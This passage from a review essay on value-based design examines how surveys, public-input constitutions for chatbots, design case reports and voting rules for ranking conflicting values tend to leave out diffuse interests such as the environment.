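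The environment came up far more readily in answers to a question about threats to a country than in answers to the Vienna questions about a toy or a delivery app. The researchers suspect that bushfires in 2020 and floods in 2022 heightened this concern. Worry about climate change also differs from worry about a machine's effect on nature, since the participants mostly thought autonomous systems would help against climate change.

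The environment then largely disappeared as the researchers turned the discussion into a survey. They left out the tree-planting drone and kept the bomb-dropping drone and the mine vessel, because they had plenty of material on both and wanted to compare an offensive system with a defensive one. When they translated values into design options, none of the four options for the mine vessel, now a submarine, concerned marine life. The elicitation had captured this interest, since stakeholders had named it, but the public could not vote on it.

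### What 1,980 Australians chose

The survey ran from March to May 2023. The researchers recruited 1,980 people from a commercial online panel to match the Australian population by age, gender and education, and weighted the answers to correct for remaining differences. If the panel were a random sample, a result of 18 per cent would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Every feature had a price, and respondents could not submit a design that exceeded the budget, which covered only about a quarter of what was on offer.

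For the submarine, respondents used four sliders to set the amount of human control, extra sonar sensors, Australian-made parts and extra batteries. By default, the submarine would blow up a mine on its own if it was 99 per cent sure it had found one. About 31 per cent of respondents left it fully autonomous, and 61 per cent chose the smallest increase in human control, which requires the submarine to get permission when it is less than 99 per cent sure. Only 7 per cent chose more human control than that. Australian parts and better sensors were more popular, with about three quarters of respondents paying for at least some of each.

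For the drone, respondents picked from seven features:

| Feature of the armed drone | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% |
| Limits on where it can operate | between 18% and 32% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

The clasp for spreading seeds was the only option in either task with an obvious link to nature, and it came second to last. Its low ranking is poor evidence of how much Australians value the environment, because someone who cares a great deal about forests may see no point in fitting a seed spreader to a bomber. A slider for protecting whales from the submarine would have been a much better test.

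Respondents' written reasons showed that some of the researchers' assumptions were wrong. The researchers had offered video recordings as a way to serve accountability, but respondents often wanted the recordings in order to check whether a bomb had hit the right target or to improve the drone. If the researchers had only counted features, they would have attributed the wrong value to these people. The reasons also explain why someone might want less human control under water, where fewer people are around to get hurt, than in the air.

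The free-text explanations did not add the environment as a concern. Their main themes were self-reliance, reliable machines, distrust of AI, and safety. Respondents mentioned floods and bushfires, but as dangers to Australians that a drone might help with. People explaining a choice tend to write about the options they were given, so free text adds depth to a list of options but is unlikely to make up for what the list omits.

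The design tasks also let respondents improve the drone or decline to improve it, but not vote against building it. When the researchers asked directly, 33 per cent of respondents did not support autonomous systems that select and attack targets. A design team that saw only the chosen features might mistake these opponents for people who wanted a drone with few improvements.

The study also left out most of the people whom the drone could kill. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had identified citizens of hostile nations as stakeholders, but excluded people outside Australia because including them would have complicated and delayed ethics approval. Even a perfectly representative sample of Australians would not represent the people excluded.

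### Public input into AI models

Developers have also tried consulting the public about chatbots, which reach far more people than a submarine does. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to write rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the result became a constitution, meaning a list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but they all had to know something about generative AI already.

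Software sorted the participants by opinion into two groups. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. A statement accepted by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off of 0.723. Either group can block a statement, so the process is stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule protects a minority from the majority, but it also excludes any interest that one group distrusts, however much the other cares about it.

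The outcome, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), has 75 principles. A few concern society, such as one favouring responses that encourage "the common good between humans" and help communities flourish. None mentions the environment, animals or future generations. The organisers had supplied 21 example statements, none about nature. Neither the example that put the common good above individual preferences nor the one that put individual liberty above collective welfare is among the final 75. Selecting principles by broad agreement favours those that require no sacrifice from anyone, such as honesty and kindness.

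The constitution that Anthropic wrote itself represents future people slightly better than the public's version does. It calls for the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", whereas the public's version calls only for the one less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity. Neither document mentions the environment.

The lack of environmental proposals probably has more to do with the consultation's scope than with indifference. The organisers asked for rules about a chatbot's behaviour, and removed statements that training could not put into effect, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. If someone had proposed that the chatbot use less water, the organisers would presumably have removed that too. Water use depends on decisions about hardware and data centres, and nobody consulted the participants about those.

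Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for stereotypes and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. However, *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows each principle.

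Researchers have since used the public's list to test other models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a method for making the people who rate a model's answers resemble US adults, and tests the resulting models with 40 questions on each of the list's 75 principles. Because the 2023 list omits nature, a model could answer all 3,000 questions perfectly without ever taking nature into account.

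OpenAI took a different approach in 2025, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. A model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and conspiracy theories. The company adopted some proposed changes to the document, postponed others and rejected the rest, so the exercise affected its models only indirectly, through the Model Spec.

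The 80 per cent figure covers only prompts that OpenAI had selected. The company also concedes that the study captured individual preferences "without necessarily considering broader social factors", such as the use of a model for large-scale political persuasion. Someone who ranks four answers to a single prompt has no particular reason to imagine use at scale, which VBE's questions ask people to do.

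In the same study, participants rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. A short version has at most four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with each other. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes a criterion that the answer should point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The short version keeps this concern about society in a weaker form, as a criterion that the answer should mention the effect on gender equality. The prompts covered matters such as fairness, objectivity and empathy, so participants had little occasion to mention nature.

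Choosing criteria by average rating could help a diffuse interest more than counting mentions does. Participants did not see the criteria that others had added, so each was rated only by the participant who wrote it, and one person who felt strongly could give it a high average. Even so, Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They offer the criteria as a way to measure models and have not reported training one on them. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

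### First reactions and considered judgements

Participants in these exercises mostly answered alone and quickly. The flood survey took 20 to 30 minutes, and a vote on a chatbot rule takes a few seconds. The angler and the shopkeeper at the data centre workshop might change their minds after hearing each other or a biologist, but a survey records only what they thought beforehand. OpenAI accepts that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, and says that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists frequent shifts in public opinion among the problems revealed by the company's earlier grants for democratic experiments, and opinions that shift easily may not have been carefully considered.

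In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine broad input with deliberation, using the example of a publicly run Danish model. Citizens would propose provisions, and a deliberative body would mark each one as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For contested provisions, the minority's wording would appear next to the majority's. A principle about rivers that lost the vote would thus stay in the document, and later members could take it up again.

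Under the proposal, however, contested status requires a disagreement that survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a constituency rather than to individuals. Fish can meet the last condition only if a recognisable group of people takes up their cause, so one angler would not be enough.

Nobody has yet tried the procedure with real citizens. Beltoft and colleagues simulated it and found that the constitution stayed stable even if half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people with good intentions held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. This is some reassurance against sabotage, but it does not address the risk that well-meaning members will overlook something, such as a river.

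Participants in such exercises rarely make the final decision either. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that people provide input but have no power over the model's final form. In OpenAI's case, the company was less likely to adopt changes to more fundamental rules. The same discretion could benefit nature, since a developer can add an environmental principle that no respondent proposed.

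## Case reports from design projects

Survey respondents choose among options that someone else has drawn up. Reports on design projects describe how such options are drawn up, including whom the team invited, what those people said and how the team interpreted it. Most of the groups are tiny, and the authors usually ran the project they report on. But a good report traces an interest through the project in enough detail to show where it was dropped.

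### UrbanSim and the residents who never use it

UrbanSim is a computer simulation that helps planners compare options, such as a motorway and a railway line, by forecasting how households, businesses and property developers would respond over 20 to 30 years. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) reports a test in which UrbanSim's developers started with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and ran the model to 1994. The forecast and actual locations of jobs had a correlation of 0.92 when compared within a radius of one 150-metre grid cell.

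Planners operate UrbanSim, a land-use tool, so nearly all residents are indirect stakeholders. The developers committed to supporting fairness, accountability and democracy. They left all other values to the stakeholders, so environmental sustainability had the same standing as property rights. The team also held regular reviews to restrain its own advocacy for the environment. Such neutrality is sensible in a tool that opposing parties have to trust, but it makes environmental protection depend on how effectively stakeholders argue for it.

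UrbanSim represents contested values as indicators, which are numbers that the program calculates for each scenario, such as the acres of rural land that become urban each year or the share of trips made on foot. Modelling walking requires a finer map than modelling car travel, and Friedman and colleagues give this as an example of a value that shaped the software itself. Without the finer map, planners could not tell which of two plans would leave residents with a walkable neighbourhood. Residents can benefit from the walking indicator even if they never use the program.

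UrbanSim's developers also had to handle open advocacy. In *Informing public deliberation*, Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) describe the challenge of fairly presenting the positions of parties who disagree fundamentally. They modelled their approach on Washington State's voter pamphlet, where the attorney general describes a proposed law and each side then writes its own argument. UrbanSim likewise has technical pages that define each indicator and separate pages where organisations explain which indicators matter and why.

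In *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, Friedman, Borning and colleagues (2008) recruited three organisations for these pages: Northwest Environment Watch, an environmental group; King County, which includes Seattle; and the Washington Association of Realtors, which represents estate agents. All three asked the researchers to write a first draft from the organisations' published material. The environmental group's page criticised sprawl, partly for destroying farmland and open space, and directed readers to population density. The estate agents' page called for plenty of housing and directed readers to the acres of vacant land suitable for building. The two pages could therefore lead readers to opposite judgements about building on the same field.

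The organisations also asked for indicators that UrbanSim lacked, and the developers added 13:

| Category | Indicators before | Added | Examples of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 8 | 0 | |
| Environmental impacts | 0 | 4 | Greenhouse gas emissions, petrol consumption per person |
| Households and population | 10 | 1 | Share of people living in compact neighbourhoods |
| Land use and property | 23 | 0 | |
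| Transport | 0 | 8 | Share of trips by public transport |

The zero for the environment slightly exaggerates the gap, because some land-use figures, such as the loss of rural land, also bear on nature. But the interface had grouped indicators under an environmental heading since at least 2003, and the developers' classification, which had categories for air, water, vegetation, animals and the consumption of resources, showed that something was missing. The technical difficulty of connecting UrbanSim to a separate travel model held up the work. According to Friedman and colleagues, requests from the environmental group and the county were pivotal in making it a priority.

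So a proxy can change a product, at least when a list of categories supports its request. The proxies here did less for a river, since both environmental indicators the researchers name depend heavily on how much people drive, and neither measures what happens to water or fish.

Twenty Seattle residents, most of them highly educated, then tried the system in 90-minute interviews. Of those who gave an opinion, all found the system as a whole useful for supporting diverse opinions, and 89 per cent found it useful for the democratic process. Only 55 per cent were confident that it would not discriminate against anyone if it were the only source of information about indicators. One complaint was that less organised groups had no access. The researchers had preferred partners with published views, which created a new form of the problem Olson described, because an interest that nobody organises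 around has no publications. People born in 2090 are represented even less, because a 30-year forecast ends long before their birth.

By 2008 planners in Houston were using UrbanSim, and agencies around Seattle and Salt Lake City were preparing to use it. The researchers had not yet tried the organisations' pages on a major public decision. Their report documents a change in the software but no resulting change to roads or wetlands.

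### Workshops on an app for lung patients

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) makes breathing difficult, and patients sometimes suddenly get worse. An app called Aerial estimates the risk of such a flare-up from a questionnaire and three sensors. Depending on the risk, it advises patients to save their energy, take more medication or contact a doctor. If it sends people to the doctor for mild symptoms, it protects its users but leaves fewer appointments for everyone else, so choosing the threshold means weighing each user's interest against the interests of many other patients.

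In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, a 2025 conference paper, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues used the app to develop workshop methods at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They first considered existing methods. Interviews take a lot of time and don't let people respond to each other. Questionnaires in which people rank a fixed set of values reveal little about their reasons. A value hierarchy breaks a value down into norms and then into design requirements, but offers little guidance on how to get its contents from stakeholders.

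Ziegfeld and colleagues also looked at *Begeleidingsethiek* (roughly "guidance ethics"), a Dutch method in which participants identify stakeholders who are not in the room and think through how a technology might affect people. They judged the method's results too general to determine how an app should behave. Their own workshops had no separate step for identifying absent parties, and this probably affected the outcome.

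In preparation, a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients talked about the dilemmas of living with COPD and treating it. The researchers turned these dilemmas into three short fictional stories about responsibility. Three of their colleagues at TNO then discussed the stories for two hours. They debated, for example, whether a smoker with worse symptoms should see the doctor more often than a non-smoker who takes care of her health. They found it hard to name values and mostly offered personal examples, which the facilitator and later the researchers translated into value terms.

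The researchers identified ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. Several of these concern society, but none concerns nature, since "sustainable" referred to the health system and to patients' quality of life in the long run. Yet the app can affect the environment, because it sometimes advises extra puffs of an inhaler, and some inhalers release propellants that are powerful greenhouse gases.

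Ziegfeld and colleagues chose to study autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare more closely. They used the research literature to break each value into measurable factors, such as pain or social support, and printed the factors on cards. A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD then spent two and a half hours working with the cards and a game board. They selected three factors, ranked them, and placed coloured poker chips on five-point scales to show which advice was acceptable at which level. For instance, a green chip on levels 1 and 2 meant the app could recommend care at home without medication.

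The participants made an important improvement on the literature by adding shortness of breath on a blank card. The cards included pain, but COPD patients struggle for breath more often, so the group made shortness of breath one of its three factors. The paper is inconsistent about the other two factors. It lists lifestyle among the three in one place and describes it as left out in another.

When two factors called for different advice, the group wanted the app to give the more cautious advice. They also agreed that it should ignore staff shortages, because these should not limit a patient's care. Pressure on healthcare had been kept through the first workshop and the researchers' selection, but it lost its influence when three clinicians decided what the app should do. The participants explained that shortages were uncommon in COPD care, and Ziegfeld and colleagues think they might have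 answered differently during one. That is plausible, but clinicians can also be expected to put the patient in front of them first. A receptionist at an overbooked practice might have argued for a higher threshold.

Ziegfeld and colleagues present these results mainly to illustrate their method. They have not yet worked out how to turn such discussions into numbers a model could use, so the workshops did not change the app's advice.

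### Finding values in a chatbot's conversations

In early 2024 a European public employment service released a career-counselling chatbot built on ChatGPT. Users soon complained about false information and biased answers. Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, used the categories of VBE to analyse what the chatbot had written, without interviewing anyone. Spiekermann is one of the authors. They narrowed the material down as follows:

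1. They began with all 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. Many people were only playing with the chatbot, for instance by asking it how to make lasagne.
2. They kept 1,863 sessions in the dominant language in which users had written more than one message, without using the ready-made prompts or restarting the conversation.
3. From these they selected 187 sessions in which users disclosed something sensitive, such as illness, financial distress, pregnancy or migrant status.
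4. Coders compared each of the chatbot's 593 replies in these sessions with nine values and described any harm to the user. Five researchers had drawn up an initial list of values from a random sample of conversations.

The nine values are attentivity, helpfulness, coherence, constructiveness, courtesy, prudence, sensitivity, truthfulness and clarity. The coders found 32 ways the chatbot had violated them. Attentivity, which means keeping track of what has come up in the conversation, had the most problems, which appeared in 26 per cent of replies. The chatbot recommended teaching to someone who had just said they no longer wanted to be a teacher. It also assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, and suggested a career in dietetics to an overweight person.

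Few workshop participants would have predicted that last suggestion. Logs record what a system did to people, including people who would never attend a workshop because they are ill or looking for work. Logs can also help engineers find the cause of a problem. Motnikar and colleagues suggest giving the model stricter instructions if its replies are discourteous, and note that false information may come from the databases it uses.

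The values come from the researchers rather than from the users whose logs they studied. No user said whether "Dear Sir" was too formal, for example. The coders settled their disagreements through discussion. They calculated no measure of agreement because they thought such measures oversimplify, so readers can't tell how often two coders would independently spot the same fault. The researchers also kept sessions in only one of the more than fifty languages people had used, which probably excluded many of the migrants they wanted to consider.

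Society's interests largely disappeared in the coding. The public had complained about gender bias in particular. Motnikar and colleagues argue that this is several problems: the chatbot has to recognise when gender is relevant (prudence), give suitable answers (helpfulness), address people properly (courtesy) and remain consistent (coherence). This breakdown is useful to an engineer, but equality is not among the nine values, so society's interest in a fair labour market is recorded only as four ways of serving an individual user better.

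A chatbot could do well on all four and still reinforce stereotypes. For example, it might politely recommend nursing to most women and engineering to most men, with each recommendation fitting what the user has said. A coder reading one conversation at a time would find little to object to, because the pattern would show only in a comparison of thousands of users. The logs might allow such a comparison, although the service collected no demographic information beyond what users typed.

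Environmental effects are even harder to find this way, because transcripts don't record the water or electricity used to produce a reply. A team would have to combine the logs with VBE's question about use at scale, or with meter readings. The study describes no revised version of the chatbot, and because the original ran on GPT-3.5, the frequencies are weak evidence about current systems.

### Speaking for frogs and trees

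No one in these projects represented an animal or a plant. Other designers have tried to, and *Understanding the Needs of Nonhuman Stakeholders in Design Process* (Yanlıç and Coşkun, 2024) identifies 17 methods for doing so in 30 papers. The field also counts manufactured things, such as kettles and scooters, as non-human. There are 23 studies of animals and manufactured things, compared with five of plants, six of microbes and four of inanimate nature, such as air, sea and soil. A team that wants to represent a river therefore has few studies to draw on.

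Many of the methods rely on imagination. In one, a person studies time-lapse photographs of a scooter's day and then answers an interviewer's questions as the scooter. In another, six people provide voices for mosses filmed under a microscope. Personas are more practical. A persona is a fictional individual who represents a whole group, usually with needs, fears and habits that a team can check a design against. Designers who wanted to represent frogs consulted amphibian biologists and collected frog calls with experts.

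Designers who have used personas report that they help a team keep the animal in mind and agree on what it needs. They also warn that people can use a persona to justify decisions made for human reasons, and that a persona of a typical dog hides the differences between real dogs. The designers were assessing their own methods, and their reports do not establish that any frog or dog benefited. Users of another method, in which participants sketch how a species perceives its surroundings, concede that the species' perspective may not carry over into the final design.

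Cooper (2022), in *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?*, proposes a more systematic procedure for a real project, the smart street lights of Queanbeyan in Australia, which brighten when pedestrians are near. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. They need not believe that it has a mind, so a designer can use the procedure without settling whether nature can be a stakeholder. For a tree beside one of the lamps, it goes as follows:

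1. Treat the tree as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation. Plants use light to regulate their daily rhythms and the seasons of their growth, so the tree would believe in growing in step with natural light.
3. Work out what it ought to want, which is suitable light at natural times.
4. Predict what it would argue for in a design meeting. It would ask for as little disruption from artificial light as possible.

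The council can then weigh this position against residents' wish for a well-lit pavement. Cooper also tried the procedure on air, which in a sense has a stake in darkness. A chemical that helps clean the air at night breaks down in sunlight, and artificial light can interfere with the process. But Cooper could not say what a particle of air would want, or which air should take part in the meeting. A river would probably be hard to represent for the same reasons, though its fish would be easier. Forests are also difficult to represent, because what is good for the forest may be bad for a particular tree.

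Cooper's exercise was a thought experiment without participants, so it doesn't show how people in a planning meeting would react to views attributed to a tree. It is cheap enough for an ordinary council to repeat.

### An AI koala in a bushfire exercise

Tran, Wong and colleagues (2026) report such reactions in *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*. At a 2025 conference, fifteen human-computer interaction researchers, from doctoral students to senior academics, split into three groups and imagined that they were planning for bushfires.

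The groups started without any special technology. Each chose a non-human and discussed how to represent it. Two groups chose the gum tree, and one of them suggested simulating fires and letting people experience a landscape without trees. The third group chose the platypus and treated it as an individual with a story. Planners could follow it through a typical day using cameras mounted on animals.

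Each group then talked to a conversational AI koala on a website for 10 to 15 minutes. The organisers had used interviews with specialists to write instructions on its identity, its tone and the limits of its knowledge. Participants asked questions aloud, heard its answers and saw a transcript on the screen. Afterwards, an organiser put on a virtual reality headset and projected the view onto a large screen, so that everybody could question the same koala while seeing it in its surroundings, along with information such as which trees it feeds on.

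The surroundings persuaded people most. When participants saw the koala crossing a road, they found the problem more concrete and easier to reason about than when they only heard about it. They also found speaking to the koala more accessible than typing.

The participants had many more doubts. The koala had an American accent and struck them as a generic chatbot that lectured. Because it was always listening, people hesitated to talk while it answered, so they spoke less to each other. Several thought it informed them without standing up for anything, whereas an advocate would have challenged their assumptions and asked its own questions. They doubted that one koala could speak for a whole population, let alone other species. In the headset view it stood like a statue, and one participant worried about turning animals into "Disney characters". Some thought a ranger might be a better spokesperson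 in certain settings.

The accent is easy to fix, and animators can make the koala move, but participants' questions about trust are harder to answer. They asked where the koala's information came from and how anyone could check it, and they suggested adding real footage to counter the polished look of planning images. A more lifelike koala would have more influence on a meeting even if it were based on no better information about koalas, so improving the technology could make this problem worse.

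None of the participants took part as planners or produced a plan. People who design such tools for a living may pay unusual attention to details such as voice and realism, while officials might care more about whether the koala's advice is compatible with building regulations. Tran and colleagues have begun a further study with people who work in crisis planning.

### Do designers just hear their own views?

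A designer who writes the instructions for a koala persona and then asks it for its opinion may get her own views back. Cooper accepts that a designer's perspective will inevitably influence any prediction of what a tree would want, and adds that the argument for dimmer lights came entirely from desk research. In a possible example from the bushfire exercise, one group represented the gum tree through its fuel load, its heat and the way it burns, much as a fire service already sees it.

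Designers still influence an AI proxy's answers. They choose which parts of their interviews go into its instructions, and when the instructions don't cover something, the language model draws on what people have written about koalas. If the koala proxy then produces a request for more nature reserves, it is hard to tell whether this reflects what koalas need or what people expect a koala to say.

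One reply is that ecological data can constrain the proxy. Cooper suggests that a council could define the signs of a thriving tree, measure real trees against them over time, and adjust the lights accordingly. Queanbeyan could, for example, dim the lamps in half of its streets for two years and record when the trees come into bud. If the trees under brighter lamps budded two weeks early, this would support the claim that trees would dim the lights. If there was no difference, the designers would have to look for another effect or drop the claim. Similarly, citing the survey or measurement behind each of the koala's statements would help with participants' doubts about it.

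The reply works well for facts about what a tree or a fish needs. It works less well for choosing what to measure, since a tree can have a full crown of leaves and still be useless to moths. It also doesn't settle how to weigh darkness against pedestrians' feeling of safety. John O'Neill asks that a proxy have both knowledge and care, but sensors supply only knowledge, so a person still has to care how the tree does, even when the measurements are inconvenient.

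### From a feasible procedure to a better product

Case reports are good evidence that a procedure is feasible. They show, for example, that estate agents and environmentalists can present their views side by side on one website, and that three clinicians can agree on thresholds for medical advice in an afternoon.

Showing that a team has found all the values that matter is much harder, because nobody knows how many there are. A team could roughly estimate the number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches. If two groups work independently and each name 20 values, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together the groups have named 30, so about 10 are still missing. The estimate is reliable only if the values one group misses are no harder than the rest for the other group to find. Both groups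 tend to miss a diffuse interest for the same reason, so the estimate would be too low in the cases where a team most needs it.

Showing that a method changed a product requires at least a before-and-after comparison, which UrbanSim's count of indicators provides. Even then, thoughtful designers using traditional approaches might have added much the same indicators, a possibility Friedman and colleagues raise themselves. They believe that value sensitive design made a difference by drawing their attention to indirect stakeholders and making them set priorities openly. They add that in a field as contentious as urban planning, a fair process matters as well as the final design.

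Both points are reasonable, but working out how much of the change was due to the method would take a parallel comparison, which Winkler remarked nobody had yet made. That comparison would also have to include projects that went badly. Teams whose workshops produced nothing useful have little reason to write them up, so the published cases are probably more successful than most.

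## Formal analysis of methods for ranking conflicting values

Even a team that has found every relevant value may be unable to serve them all. Two values conflict when the best design for one is not the best for the other and neither value always takes priority. The clinicians who set thresholds for the lung patients' app faced this conflict because being more cautious with each patient left fewer appointments for others.

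Designers have several methods for settling conflicts between values. Anyone can test these methods on paper by working out what result each gives for a particular set of stakeholder answers.

| Method | What goes in | Rule | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, as in IEEE 7000 | Core values and seven criteria | Leaders and stakeholder representatives agree on an order that meets the criteria | An order of values |
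| Voting | Each participant's ranking | Count first choices, points or majorities | Usually an order of values |
| Value dams and flows | Stakeholders' reactions to each feature | Drop features with too many strong objectors, then favour popular ones | A set of features |
| Best-worst method | Experts' comparisons between values | Find the weights that fit the comparisons best | A weight for each value |
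| Cost-benefit analysis | A price for every effect | Subtract costs from benefits | A sum of money for each design |
| Thresholds | A minimum for each value | Reject any design that falls short | Several acceptable designs, one or none |
| Designing the conflict away | The values and the technical possibilities | Look for a design that serves all the values | A new design, if there is one |

Ranking values is not enough to choose a design, because people can agree that privacy comes first and still disagree about whether an app should track customers.

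### Twenty people and three values

Suppose a shop is planning an app like the one the Vienna students studied, which tracks customers so that staff can find anyone who needs help. The tracking runs day and night on servers that use a lot of electricity. Twenty stakeholder representatives rank three values:

| Representatives | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Privacy | Helpfulness | Low energy use |
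| 7 | Helpfulness | Low energy use | Privacy |
| 5 | Low energy use | Privacy | Helpfulness |

If only first choices count, privacy wins with eight first choices. The Borda count gives a value two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. Helpfulness then wins with 22 points, ahead of privacy with 21 and low energy use with 17.

Comparing the values in pairs produces a cycle with no overall winner. Privacy beats helpfulness by 13 to 7, helpfulness beats low energy use by 15 to 5, and low energy use beats privacy by 12 to 8. If the Value Lead holds a vote between two values and then a second vote between the winner and the remaining value, the value that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

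Under the Borda count, adding a value to the list can also reverse the order of two others. If nobody had thought of energy use, just as none of the 18 telemedicine teams named an environmental value, the same people would choose only between privacy and helpfulness, and privacy would win by 13 to 7. Adding low energy use puts helpfulness ahead, although nobody's preference between the two has changed. A conscientious Value Lead who adds an environmental value may thus change the outcome of the choice between privacy and helpfulness, which has nothing to do with the environment.

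VBE relies on agreement rather than a vote, which may work well when leaders and representatives can persuade each other. If they can't, someone has to choose a voting rule or impose a decision, and in this example the winner depends on which rule is chosen.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

Perhaps a cleverer voting rule would avoid these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that none can avoid them all. When at least two people rank at least three options, no rule based on their rankings alone meets all of these conditions:

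- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a complete and consistent order, without cycles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

Majority voting on pairs fails the condition about consistency, and the Borda count fails the one about each pair standing on its own.

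A workshop can still produce a consistent group ranking despite the theorem. If all twenty representatives had the same ranking, any sensible rule would reproduce it. If every ranking were equally likely, a large group ranking three values would produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. Members of real groups usually agree more than this assumption implies, so cycles are probably rarer.

Replacing a group with one expert doesn't remove the problem, because Arrow's proof also applies to a single designer choosing between designs. The designer ranks the designs by each value, whereas earlier each person ranked the values. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C for privacy; B, C, A for helpfulness; and C, A, B for low energy use. Then A is better than B on two of the three values, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. The philosopher Maarten Franssen has argued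 that Arrow's conditions are reasonable for engineering decisions of this kind.

A designer can choose between conflicting values if she has more information about how they compare. If she can say how many kilowatt-hours a minute of a customer's time is worth, she can add up gains and losses in a common unit. If she can only say whether design A's poor privacy is worse than design B's heavy energy use, she can still choose the design whose worst score is least bad. This rule protects against a very bad score on any one value, but it can also reject a large improvement in helpfulness because of a tiny loss of privacy.

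For diffuse interests, Arrow's theorem matters less than the choice of whose rankings count, which Arrow took as given. Even a rule that met all five conditions would leave out interests that no representative cared about, such as the health of a river. The unanimity condition would require this, because if every representative ranks helpfulness above low energy use, the group ranking must do the same.

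### How many seats nature should get

The obvious remedy is to give nature some seats. Suppose the shop adds proxies who rank low energy use first, privacy second and helpfulness third. The Borda points are then:

| Proxies for nature | Privacy | Helpfulness | Low energy use | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 22 | 17 | Helpfulness |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 19 | Tie between privacy and helpfulness |
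| 2 | 23 | 22 | 21 | Privacy |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 23 | Privacy |
| 4 | 25 | 22 | 25 | Tie between privacy and low energy use |
| 5 | 26 | 22 | 27 | Low energy use |

The number of proxy seats determines the result, and the number needed depends on the voting rule. Low energy use needs four proxies to win on first choices and eleven to beat both other values in head-to-head votes.

The proxies' opinions about privacy also affect the result, although a river has no stake in whether a shop knows where its customers are. If the two proxies in the table had ranked helpfulness second, helpfulness would have won instead of privacy. It would be fairer to let proxies leave the order of privacy and helpfulness open and split the remaining point between them. Four proxies would then be enough for low energy use to win.

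Elicitation can't determine how many seats nature should get. A team can ask the twenty representatives, but then they decide how much of their own power to share. Counting those affected doesn't help either, since nobody knows how many fish should count for one customer. A team could justify one seat because nature is one entry on the stakeholder list, or five because that matches the smallest group of people.

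*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes unknown norms from indeterminate ones. A system might learn an unknown norm from enough data about people, but an indeterminate norm has no prior standard or consensus behind it, so there is nothing yet to learn. The number of seats for nature seems to be indeterminate, so a larger survey wouldn't reveal it.

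### Letting a minority block a feature

The value dams and flows method applies to features rather than values. The team first removes the dams, which are features that even a small minority strongly opposes, and then favours the flows, which are features that many stakeholders like.

Jessica Miller and colleagues used the method in 2007 on a system for sharing code within a large software organisation. Employees objected to a record of who searched for what, but many wanted to know how often colleagues used their contributions. The designers therefore recorded how often people used each piece of code and let users rank contributions, but did not log individual searches. Friedman and colleagues report that other researchers used the method to rule out ways of securing heart implants that patients found objectionable.

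In the shop, suppose the five representatives who put low energy use first, 25 per cent of the group, strongly object to tracking customers day and night. A dam set at 20 per cent would block the feature, but one set at 30 per cent would not. Friedman and colleagues say the right threshold is an open research question and mention a rule of thumb of about 7 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, two of the twenty representatives could block the feature.

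A low threshold helps a diffuse interest because a few determined people can reach it without a majority. If none of the twenty objected, three proxies for nature would make up 13 per cent of the enlarged group and could still stop the feature. In an online survey of 1,000 customers, the same three would make up 0.3 per cent and have no effect. The survey would need 112 proxies to reach 10 per cent. The method therefore protects a river best in small meetings, unless the team exempts its proxies from the percentage and gives them their own veto.

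But everyone else gets the same power to block a design. Two impatient customers could block a slower service that saves electricity, and if each of the three groups objects to a different design, a threshold of 20 per cent may rule out every option. The threshold also doesn't distinguish between someone who fears for a river and someone who dislikes change, so the team has to consider why people object as well as how many do.

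### Weights from comparisons

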